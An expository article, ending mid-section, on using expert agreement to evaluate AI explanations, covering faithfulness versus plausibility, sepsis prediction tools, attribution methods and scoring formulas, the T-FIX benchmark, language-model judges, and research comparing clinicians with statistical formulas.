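# Expert agreement as a test of AI explanations

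## What AI explanations are and what makes one faithful

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model gave that output. It may be a ranking of the inputs that counted most, a coloured overlay on an image, or a few sentences of written reasons. The field of explainable AI develops methods for producing these accounts, because most modern models contain too many internal numbers for anyone to work out the reasons by reading them. To judge whether an explanation is good, developers often ask people who know the subject. An explanation of a medical model's output passes if a doctor would give the same reasons, or at least approve of them. The degree of this match is called expert agreement, and it is an intuitive check, though it is less obvious what it tests.

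Suppose a hospital runs a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model flags a patient as high risk, and the screen lists three reasons beside the score: a high level of procalcitonin (a blood marker of infection), fast breathing, and low systolic blood pressure. A physician reads the list and agrees that it fits sepsis.

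The patient is imaginary, but the screen is similar to that of a real tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina et al., 2024) describes how the tool takes up to 22 inputs from a patient's record (age, vital signs, blood tests) and sorts patients into four levels of risk. Procalcitonin, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure were the three most influential inputs across the patients whose records the researchers used to build it. The screen shows a number from 0 to 100 and, as MedTech Dive reported, ranks all 22 inputs by how much each contributed to that patient's risk.

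### Three questions in one nod

The physician's nod runs together three questions.

Clinicians can check a sepsis prediction against a careful diagnosis made a day or so later. To validate the ImmunoScore, clinicians reviewed hospital charts and decided which patients had met the definition of sepsis within 24 hours. Among 698 patients from hospitals not involved in building the tool, a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time.

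A physician is well placed to judge whether these are good medical reasons, because that is a question about the human body. High procalcitonin, fast breathing and low blood pressure would be good reasons to worry about sepsis even if no AI were involved.

Whether an explanation gives the model's reasons is a question about software, which medical training does not directly help answer. A "reason" here is just an input or a step of calculation that actually produced the output.

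The answers to these questions can differ. The model can be right about this patient by luck, or for a reason that no physician would accept. It can also be right and give an excellent medical argument that had nothing to do with the result. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about medical chatbots, noting that an answer can be correct and complete even though the model's "stated reasoning did not cause its answer".

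People do confuse these questions in practice. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 30 clinicians the ImmunoScore's interface with and without the contribution of each input. In all 240 assessments the clinicians reported that the contributions improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result, and in 235 they read the contributions correctly. These are good results for the display, but the study measured correct reading and a feeling of understanding, and a clinician could have both even if the list of contributions misdescribed the algorithm.

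*Integrating Feature Selection, Machine Learning, and SHAP Explainability*, a study of severe acute pancreatitis, reports that the most influential inputs were clinically intuitive and cites this as "reassurance that the model is relying on meaningful patterns". The method used to rank the inputs does its calculations on the model itself, so the reassurance does not rest only on the inputs being familiar, but how much their familiarity adds is an open question.

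### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input (each "feature") a number for its contribution to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the task as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. The ImmunoScore's developers used a well-known method called SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. SHAP imagines adding the inputs one at a time, notes how far each one moves the prediction as it joins, and averages that movement over the possible orders. The contributions then add up:

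prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions

Suppose the average predicted risk is 0.30 and this patient's is 0.72. The display might show procalcitonin +0.20, breathing rate +0.12, blood pressure +0.07 and everything else +0.03, which add up to the difference of 0.42.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference cases, and these match the effect of an intervention only under further assumptions. The +0.20 for procalcitonin therefore does not necessarily mean that the prediction would fall by 0.20 if someone entered a normal value. It also does not mean that lowering the patient's procalcitonin would make the patient safer.

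Another way to get an attribution is to imitate the model with something simpler. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input by switching parts of it off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model, π sets how much each copy counts based on its closeness to the original, L measures how badly g mimics f on those copies, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in g are the explanation. The paper's opening example resembles the sepsis screen. A model predicts flu, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against, and a doctor decides whether to trust the prediction.

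A heat map is an attribution displayed over an image. For a photograph that a model has labelled "bird", the map might be bright over the wings and dark over the sky.

Highlighted text does the same for words. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses a fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots, in which the highlighted words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Researchers call a set of words highlighted without numbers a rationale, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that people often make one from an attribution. The three reasons on the physician's screen are of this sort, because they are the top of a longer ranking with the numbers removed.

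Another kind of explanation is a language model's own written reasoning, such as "The infection marker is high and blood pressure is low, so sepsis is likely." The model may write this before, with, or after its answer; step-by-step reasoning written before the answer is called chain-of-thought. Written reasoning is the most natural kind of explanation to read, and it can include facts that aren't in the input. SHAP and LIME are procedures that someone runs on a model from outside, whereas written reasoning is itself model output, usually from the same model, so it needs explaining as much as the answer does.

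### Why there is usually no answer key

A prediction can be checked against a correct answer. The FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, required this in its order authorising the ImmunoScore. The device had to be tested against a "ground truth", a reference answer for whether each patient had sepsis, with a description of how people arrived at it. The order sets no such reference for the ranking of inputs, and it is hard to see what the regulator could have asked for, since a chart records what happened to the patient, not what the model relied on.

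"Ground truth" can mean two things for an explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the correct label in the data from the features that influenced the model's prediction. Medicine has a fairly good account of the features that go with sepsis. But if a model has learned to rely on a spurious feature, a correct explanation of its output has to include that feature, which a medical textbook won't list.

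The hospital's developers can open the model and print every number in it, so secrecy is not the problem. These numbers are a complete record of the calculation, but they are not in the form of reasons.

Researchers can create a reference answer for an explanation by designing a model, or its training data, so that they know in advance what the model should rely on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations, and its companion website, from the German research centre DFKI, sorts reference answers by source. A reference based on how the data was generated can test whether an explanation matches the model, provided the model learned the intended rule, while one based on human judgment tests whether the explanation matches human expectations. Human judgment is often the only reference available for an ordinary hospital model,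 which nobody built as a test case, and this probably explains much of the popularity of asking experts.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier work and complained that many researchers were conflating them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility also covers how closely an explanation matches the reasons people would give themselves, so expert agreement is plausibility with experts as the judges. The distinction is now routine. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, organises its account of evaluation around it, and clinical papers such as *Faithful Explanations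 under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) restate it before measuring anything.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to show that an explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. An explanation consisting of all the model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no physician would get anything from it. If the explanation instead repeated the physician's own answer about which signs matter most for this patient, it would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model.

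An explanation's plausibility depends on its audience, but its faithfulness does not. A chart that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a nurse. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of an input were more relevant to the model's decision, and that claim is accurate or inaccurate whoever reads it.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than declaring it faithful or unfaithful outright. Ribeiro and colleagues had already set a weaker requirement, that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the case in question. The sepsis screen shows only three of the model's 22 inputs. Omitting the other 19 is not a fault if they barely moved the score, but it is a serious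 one if they include the input that moved it most.

An explanation's degree of faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Lyu and colleagues found no consistent formal definition in use, and two credible measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

### Four ways the screen can be

Suppose the imaginary hospital model also receives a record of what staff have already ordered for the patient, such as blood tests and antibiotics. These orders predict sepsis very well in old records because doctors place them when they already suspect sepsis, which also makes them a poor basis for an early warning. A cue that predicts the answer in the available data but isn't a sound basis for it is called a shortcut. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspect some of the data behind the Epic Sepsis Model, a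 widely used hospital tool, encodes doctors' own suspicions.

Now let the model rely either on the patient's body or on the staff's orders, and let the screen list either one.

| | Screen lists procalcitonin, breathing, blood pressure | Screen lists test and antibiotic orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relied on procalcitonin, breathing, blood pressure** | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible |
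| **Model relied on test and antibiotic orders** | Unfaithful and plausible | Faithful and implausible |

The physician can see which column the screen is in. The physician cannot see the row, and the nod depends on the column alone.

When an explanation is both faithful and plausible, a physician's agreement with it does no harm. The model relies on sensible signs and the explanation reports them, so the physician is right to be reassured.

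When the explanation is unfaithful and plausible, the physician sees the same three reasons and agrees with them, but the alert actually reflects what the staff already suspect. A hospital could get into this position without meaning to, by adding a component that writes a short justification for each alert and training it on justifications that doctors wrote in the past. The component would learn to produce what doctors write. Jacovi and Goldberg use nearly this design as their example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness.

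A faithful but implausible explanation lists the antibiotic orders. The physician disapproves because an order is not a symptom, but the list correctly exposes the model's shortcut. If the hospital scores explanations by whether physicians approve, this one fails, and the developers may look for a method that produces lists physicians prefer.

An unfaithful and implausible explanation also lists the orders, but the model actually relied on the patient's symptoms. This can happen because orders and symptoms tend to occur together, and *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* warns that SHAP can shift credit between strongly correlated inputs. The physician again finds the explanation implausible, and the hospital may drop a model that was working properly.

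Dembinsky and colleagues draw a similar grid for the bird photograph, crossing sound or flawed model logic with a faithful or unfaithful heat map. They conclude that a viewer who sees an unexpected map cannot tell whether the model or the map is at fault. Both grids simplify slightly. A faithful explanation can also look odd because the model has found a sound pattern that experts do not know about, in which case neither the model nor the explanation is at fault and the surprise is useful. A plausible but unfaithful list may also hide a different reason that is perfectly good. Experts' approval and disapproval of an explanation therefore each have more than one possible cause.

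An expert who rejects an accurate but surprising explanation misses a chance to find a fault or learn something, while one who accepts a pleasing but inaccurate explanation leaves the fault in place with an expert's approval. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will act on it and the consequences are legal.

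How much we can learn about a model from experts' agreement with an explanation depends partly on how evaluators score that agreement. It also depends partly on how accurate the experts' own predictions are and whether the reasons they give are the ones they used.

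## How agreement with experts is scored

To score an explanation against experts, an evaluator collects the experts' reasons, reduces the explanation to the same form, and calculates how closely the two match. The arithmetic is simple, but choices at each step can change the score considerably.

Evaluators can ask experts for their reasons, for instance by having doctors list the inputs that matter or outline part of an image. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation methods notes that evaluators also reuse existing annotations, such as outlines of objects in images. They then treat an outline drawn to record where a tumour is as showing which pixels a model ought to use, although no expert has said so.

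An explanation usually contains more detail than an expert's answer. A feature attribution has a number for every input, while a doctor might tick five, so the evaluator keeps only the five inputs with the largest numbers. For heat maps, *SHAMSUL* (2023), a comparison of explanation methods on chest X-rays, counted only pixels above a threshold as highlighted.

Discarding the importance values when scoring agreement loses less than it might seem to. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. All but one thought that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. Twenty-one relied most on the set of top features, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

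### The formulas

Suppose a model has ten inputs, A to J. An expert picks A, B, C, D and E as the important ones. The explanation's top five are A, B, C, D and F.

The simplest score is top-k overlap, where k is the number of inputs on each list:

top-k overlap = (inputs on both lists) / k = 4/5 = 80%

Krishna and colleagues defined this measure to compare two explanations, but it works equally well for comparing an explanation with an expert's list.

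Intersection over union (IoU) divides by everything that appears on either list:

IoU = (inputs on both lists) / (inputs on at least one list) = 4/6 = 0.67

The lists are the same as before, but the score is lower because E and F both count as mismatches. IoU is the usual measure for images, with pixels in place of inputs. A score of 0 means the highlighted region and the expert's region don't overlap, and 1 means they match exactly.

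IoU for a heat map depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the expert's region covers 100 pixels. A high threshold might highlight 50 pixels, all inside the region, for an IoU of 0.5. A lower threshold might highlight 400 pixels, including the whole region, and the IoU for the same map would fall to 0.25. The hit rate avoids this problem. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) defines it as how often the brightest point lies inside the expert's region, so it ignores the size and shape of the highlighted area.

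Rank correlation compares the order of the inputs. The common version is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's rank on one list and its rank on the other. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If the expert ranks the inputs from A to J and the explanation only swaps E and F, ρ is 0.99. An explanation with the order F, D, C, B, A, J, I, H, G, E has the same top five as that explanation, and so the same 80% overlap with the expert's, but its ρ is only 0.41. The drawback is that the expert has to rank all ten inputs, and their opinion about whether the eighth matters more than the ninth may mean little.

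None of these scores accounts for the direction of a feature's effect. An expert and an explanation can both list blood pressure but differ on whether a low value is a warning or reassuring. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed a separate measure that also requires the signs to match.

### Chance level and ceiling

The chance level for top-k overlap is k divided by the number of inputs, so the same score is much stronger evidence of agreement when there are many inputs to choose from. With ten inputs, a random choice of five would share 2.5 with the expert's five on average, an overlap of 50%, and about one random choice in ten would score 80% or better. With 22 inputs, as in the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the average for a random five falls to 23%, and only about one choice in 300 would reach 80%.

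An evaluator can correct for chance by asking how much of the distance between chance and perfection the explanation covers:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, has this form.

There is also a ceiling. Suppose a second expert looks at the same case and shares only three of the first expert's five choices.

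| | Explanation | Random choice (average) | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five overlap with first expert | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Intersection over union | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Overlap corrected for chance | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

The explanation now agrees with the first expert more closely than the second expert does. That could mean the explanation is excellent, or just that the reference is one person's opinion. If the evaluator had asked the second expert instead, the same explanation could have scored anywhere from 40%, which is worse than chance, to 80%, depending on which three inputs the experts share.

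*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tracked where five radiologists looked on 91 chest X-rays and compared the resulting gaze maps with heat maps from models. Gaze only loosely indicates a radiologist's reasons, since radiologists also look at places to rule things out. The paper first compared the maps using ordinary pixel-by-pixel correlation. One radiologist's gaze map correlated 0.632 with the average of the other four. A plain outline of the lungs, which contains no information about disease, scored 0.637, and the best heat map scored 0.437. A high score on this measure mostly showed that a map was bright over the lungs, where radiologists nearly always look.

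They then subtracted each map's similarity to the average gaze pattern across all the X-rays. The lung outline's score dropped to −0.187, the radiologists' to 0.028, and the best heat map's to 0.029. The paper concludes that heat maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. That is true on this measure, but only because the radiologists scored barely above zero. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is random, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the best heat map 0.529.

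The ceiling also varies from one finding to another. In Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues' *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2022), five radiologists drew ellipses around abnormalities on the same X-rays. The average IoU between their ellipses was 0.75 for an enlarged heart. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it was 0.29 in the first round and 0.37 in the second. A heat map with an IoU of 0.35 would therefore agree with a radiologist about as well as another radiologist would on atelectasis, but less than half as well on an enlarged heart.

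The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading because a model can score above it. *CheXseg* (2021) trained a model partly on expert annotations to outline abnormalities, and on three findings the model overlapped the reference outlines more than radiologists did, by 156% for atelectasis. One likely reason is that a model trained on annotations learns the annotators' habits, which outside radiologists don't necessarily share. A score above the ceiling may therefore reflect similarity to particular annotators more than better medical judgment.

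Published scores often need context. *Multi-Caption Guided Weakly Supervised Disease Localization on Medical Cancer Images* reports an IoU of 0.890 between the regions its model highlighted and those marked by four radiologists on 100 test images, and presents this as support for clinical relevance. The score is high by the standards of chest X-rays, but how impressive it is depends on how closely the radiologists' own markings overlap and what a crude guess at the lesion's position would score.

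### Scoring written reasons: T-FIX

Written explanations are harder to reduce to a list. DFKI's catalogue includes the option of counting the words and phrases that an explanation shares with a reference text, but this can miss agreement when two sentences give the same reason in different words. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) instead score written reasons against criteria that experts have approved. They call the result expert alignment and treat it as a quality in its own right.

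The benchmark has seven tasks from three fields, with 100 examples of each. In cosmology, a model estimates properties of the universe from maps of matter or classifies objects such as supernovae from their changing brightness. In psychology, it rates politeness or names emotions. In medicine, it marks where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery, predicts cardiac arrest, or predicts sepsis.

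For each task an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature. Experts in the field then removed wrong ones, added missing ones and revised the list until they reached a consensus. Ten experts took part across the benchmark. A language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact.
2. It drops claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction, and sorts the rest under the criteria they relate to.
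3. It labels how well each group of claims matches its criterion: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Each claim takes the best label of any group it belongs to, dropped claims take 0, and the final score is the average over all claims.

An explanation with three claims labelled complete, partial and none would score (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. A claim can be labelled complete even if it supports the wrong answer. For example, under the sepsis criterion about age over 65, "at risk because they are 72" and "not at risk because they are 37" both count as complete.

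This formula does not penalize an explanation for leaving out criteria, so an explanation with one claim that fully matches one criterion scores 1.0. Havaldar and colleagues don't require full coverage because, they argue, most good explanations use only three to five criteria. They measure coverage separately over each dataset.

One of the nine criteria on the sepsis list is that staff gave broad-spectrum antibiotics or drew blood cultures within the first two hours, because this shows that clinicians suspect a serious infection. These are the same staff orders that served as the shortcut in the imaginary hospital model, yet an explanation that cites them can get full marks. They predict the answer in this dataset because its definition of sepsis requires a blood culture or antibiotics as evidence of infection, but that doesn't make them a sound basis for an early warning. Experts' approval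 of a reason can depend on what they think the prediction is for.

Scores varied widely by task. When simply asked for an explanation, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 0.90 on the matter maps and 0.43 on sepsis. The highest sepsis score across all six models and four ways of prompting was 0.56. Asking for more elaborate reasoning generally didn't help.

Expert alignment also tracked accuracy poorly, with most correlations weak or statistically insignificant. The clearest example is the supernova task, where GPT-5-mini's explanations scored 0.89 for alignment but its classifications were correct 19% of the time. It usually named the wrong object even though its explanations discussed the right features of the light curve.

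Havaldar and colleagues present expert alignment as separate from both plausibility, which they define by what an average observer rather than an expert finds reasonable, and faithfulness, which concerns how the model reached its answer. They do not claim that a high alignment score shows faithfulness or that models should replace experts. But some of their wording goes further. They describe a high score as a sign that a model "thinks like an expert", and they infer from the weak correlations that today's best models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. The scoring uses only the text of the explanation, so it doesn't test what the models relied on. Experts may still have good reason to want explanations in terms they can check.

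### The FDA researchers' four criteria

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), US Food and Drug Administration researchers Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues also distinguish expert agreement from faithfulness. They propose judging the explanations in medical devices on four criteria. Consistency is whether similar inputs get similar explanations, for example when a patient moves slightly during a scan. Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches a human ground truth, which an evaluator can score with IoU or rank correlation. Fidelity is their word for faithfulness. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps a clinician do the task, which only a study with medical professionals can establish.

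The paper tests the first three on simulated mammograms, where the position of every lesion is known exactly. Ablation CAM, which makes a heat map by switching off parts of the model and watching the effect, did better on both plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main pattern of activity inside the model. The paper also describes a case where the two scores would differ. If a model tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image, a heat map that highlights that background would score high on fidelity but low on plausibility, because it wouldn't match an outline of the tumour.

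Lago and colleagues want evaluators to check consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and to send clinicians only the explanations that pass all three. In this example, an evaluator who followed that order strictly would discard the background heat map as implausible before testing its fidelity, and could miss the flaw in the model. The paper also advises evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which seems to me the better rule. The paper leaves the pass mark for each criterion to be decided for each application.

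### When a language model stands in for the expert

Experts are expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models to judge explanations. T-FIX uses GPT-5-mini, after experts have approved the criteria. Six of the researchers, all machine learning PhD students trained by the experts for this task, checked the model's work on 35 explanations. They rated its alignment labels 0.92 accurate on average, although their agreement with one another about these labels was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.405). The experts each reviewed 10 to 20 claims and mostly agreed with the labels.

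The choice of judge can change how models rank. Havaldar and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with two other models as judges and concluded that the results were robust. But on gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations ranked last of six with GPT-5-mini as the judge, second with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and first with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, give the language model a larger role. GPT-5.4 plays a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and, without a list of approved reasons, rates explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. To validate the judge, they recruited 48 people through Prolific, an online research panel, to rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would cancel. The average human and judge ratings had a Spearman correlation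 of 0.693.

That figure comes from 32 pairs of averages, one for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities. Pooling them mixes agreement about which qualities score higher overall with agreement about which explanation is better. If people and the model both rate explanations in general as clearer than they are actionable, the correlation can be positive even if they disagree about how the explanations rank. Within single qualities, the correlations ran from −0.894 for actionability to 1.0 for simplicity and transparency. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, so they are very unstable, and the researchers call them exploratory.

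The faithfulness ratings deserve particular suspicion. GPT-5.4 is given the explanation, some of the input values, and the names of the model type and explanation method, but it cannot inspect or run the model being explained. It rated SHAP the most faithful method and LIME the least, which could partly reflect text about them in its training data. Fleischhauer and colleagues removed inputs in the order that SHAP and LIME ranked them and measured how far the model's output moved. The change in output had almost no correlation with the faithfulness ratings (−0.127). The ratings did correlate with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input (0.66 to 0.75), although SHAP's higher scores on both may account for some of this.

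Fleischhauer and colleagues present their method as a complement to human evaluation, and suggest using it to screen large numbers of explanations before people look at a few. Its validation supports a fairly narrow use, because it tested only how well the judge's ratings track those of an online panel on one customer's case. A hospital would need to repeat the comparison with physicians. Even if the judge reproduced the physicians' ratings perfectly, it would only supply the same opinions more cheaply, with the same limits.

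## How experts compare with simple formulas at prediction

A physician who approves or rejects an explanation draws on knowledge of which signs go with which outcomes. Researchers can test that knowledge by comparing the physician's predictions with what happens. They have run such tests since the 1920s with prison psychiatrists, college counsellors, hiring panels and emergency doctors, usually giving a simple formula the same task. These studies measure the accuracy of people's predictions and diagnoses but not of their judgments about explanations, so a poor result for experts does not by itself mean that they judge explanations badly.

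In this literature, a cue is any piece of information used in a judgment, such as a test score or a symptom. Clinical judgment means combining cues in one's head, and the term applies to experts in any field, including parole boards and admissions committees. Mechanical prediction means combining cues by a fixed rule or formula, so that anyone who applies it to the same cues gets the same prediction. The formula can come from a statistical analysis of past cases or be a tally on paper.

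### The first comparisons

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders whom Illinois had released on parole. Burgess's formula used 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the person had held a job before. The score was the number of factors in the person's favour:

score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁, where each x is 1 (favourable) or 0 (unfavourable)

The formula gave every factor equal weight, so a work record counted as much as a criminal record. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that experts judged which factors were favourable. The formula therefore relied on a good deal of expert knowledge, and only the addition was mechanical.

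The formula worked well at the extremes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists had also assessed the men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Recht gives the following hit rates, with ten favourable factors as the formula's cut-off:

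| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The count did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction. It also made a prediction for everyone, while the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. If those were the harder cases, the psychiatrists' hit rates make them look somewhat more accurate than they were.

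Accounts of this study don't fully agree. Grove and Meehl report that three psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. Recht mentions two psychiatrists and 1,000 men. Grove and Meehl trace the figure of 1,000 to a mistake in a 1954 book and say the study had 1,000 cases from each of three prisons. In both accounts, the psychiatrists had no clear advantage over the formula.

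Later studies gave the experts more help. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with a preliminary interviewer's notes, the results of several other tests, and an eight-page form on which the student described things like siblings, hobbies and the magazines at home. They then interviewed the student themselves. Grove and Meehl report that the counsellors roughly matched the equation for women, but that for men the equation explained 8% more of the variation in grades.

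The gap was even larger in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. The researcher, Wittman, built a scale from 30 items in patients' histories and psychiatric examinations. She weighted the items by judgment, based on the importance earlier studies had given each one. The psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment. Outcomes fell into five categories from "unimproved" to "remission". Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had correctly placed 90% and the psychiatrists 52%. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right for about 81% and the psychiatrists for about 45%, calculated from Grove and Meehl's table. The staff also judged the outcomes, which probably helped the psychiatrists' score.

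Many of Wittman's items were impressionistic, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. The scale used a fixed rule to combine the sort of observations that psychiatrists already made, rather than replacing them with objective measurements.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected these and other studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. As Recht explains, Meehl deliberately limited the question to predictions with a small set of possible outcomes, where the expert and the formula work from the same data. Meehl thought human expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

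There were about 20 such studies by then, and the formula did as well as the experts or better in every one. Meehl had originally scored one study as a win for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. A tally like this is a crude way to review evidence because it doesn't account for the size of each study or the margin of each win. Still, the conditions did not obviously favour the formulas, since most were far from the best that statisticians could have built, and the experts had extra information in several studies.

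The book upset many clinicians and prompted a wave of new comparisons. Grove and Meehl report that over the next few decades, the formula won roughly three-fifths of the comparisons and tied in roughly two-fifths. They argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. That makes sense for a hospital choosing a method, but for judging how much experts know, a tie means that the experts predicted as well as the formula.

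### A meta-analysis of 136 studies

Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed the evidence more systematically in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They looked for studies in English, from the 1920s onwards, that predicted something about human health or behaviour and reported the accuracy of both experts and formulas. The expert and the formula had to make predictions about the same outcome for the same people. The formula could use only information the expert also had, and in most of the studies the expert had more.

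They also excluded comparisons from studies like Burgess's, where experts could decline to predict, unless the report made clear that "uncertain" meant a middling risk. In that case, they scored it as a value between yes and no. Without this rule, experts could have looked more accurate by skipping difficult cases.

The search found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to business failures, and the judges from people with no relevant experience to medical subspecialists. The formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single score to early artificial intelligence programs. Each study contributed one result, the median difference between its clinical and mechanical predictions.

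To compare studies that reported accuracy in different ways, the researchers converted the results to a common scale. For a hit rate p, this meant taking the arcsine of its square root. They treated a difference of at least 0.1 on this scale as a notable win. Grove and Meehl's example is an expert who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time:

arcsin √0.60 − arcsin √0.50 = 0.886 − 0.785 = 0.101

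The cut-off is therefore about nine or ten percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. It is smaller near the top of the scale, where improvement is harder. For example, a formula would need to be right about 87% of the time to do notably better than an expert who is right 80% of the time. For correlations, the 0.1 cut-off is roughly the difference between .50 and .57. Recht puts the cut-off at about five percentage points, but the worked example doesn't support that.

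By this standard, 63 studies notably favoured the formula, 65 showed about equal accuracy, and eight notably favoured the experts. (Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same 136 studies, which calculated effect sizes slightly differently, has 64, 64 and eight.) On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In other analyses of the data, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts did in 6% to 16%.

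By these counts, the formula was at least about as accurate as the experts in 128 of the 136 studies (94%), and the experts were at least about as accurate as the formula in 73 (54%). Advocates of formulas usually give the first figure, which is the right one for choosing a prediction method. But the second rules out the idea that experts in these fields are generally incompetent.

The experts' experience and years of professional training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) describes this as the usual conclusion of research on clinical judgment, and one that clinicians tend not to share. If this conclusion holds, an evaluator cannot assume that a panel of senior specialists predicts much better than a junior one.

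Experts trailed the formulas by a wider margin when the cues included a clinical interview. This is surprising if an interview lets an experienced clinician pick up what a form would miss.

Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight exceptions would reveal a field in which experts excel, but the exceptions were scattered across different kinds of prediction and different professions. In seven of them, the experts had more data than the formula. Grove and Meehl think that this advantage and ordinary sampling error probably explain the exceptions. Meehl later played them down a little further. In a 1996 preface to the book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he put their share at "not more than 5 percent", although eight out of 136 is nearly 6%.

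Extra data plausibly explains why experts won in the seven studies, but that explanation only settles who is better at combining the same cues. A doctor who beats the formula by knowing something that isn't in the database has still made the better prediction. Experts often do know such things in practice, so the seven studies are relevant to how a hospital should use its doctors. However, experts had extra information in most of the 136 studies and usually still didn't beat the formula.

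### Therapists, hiring panels and parole

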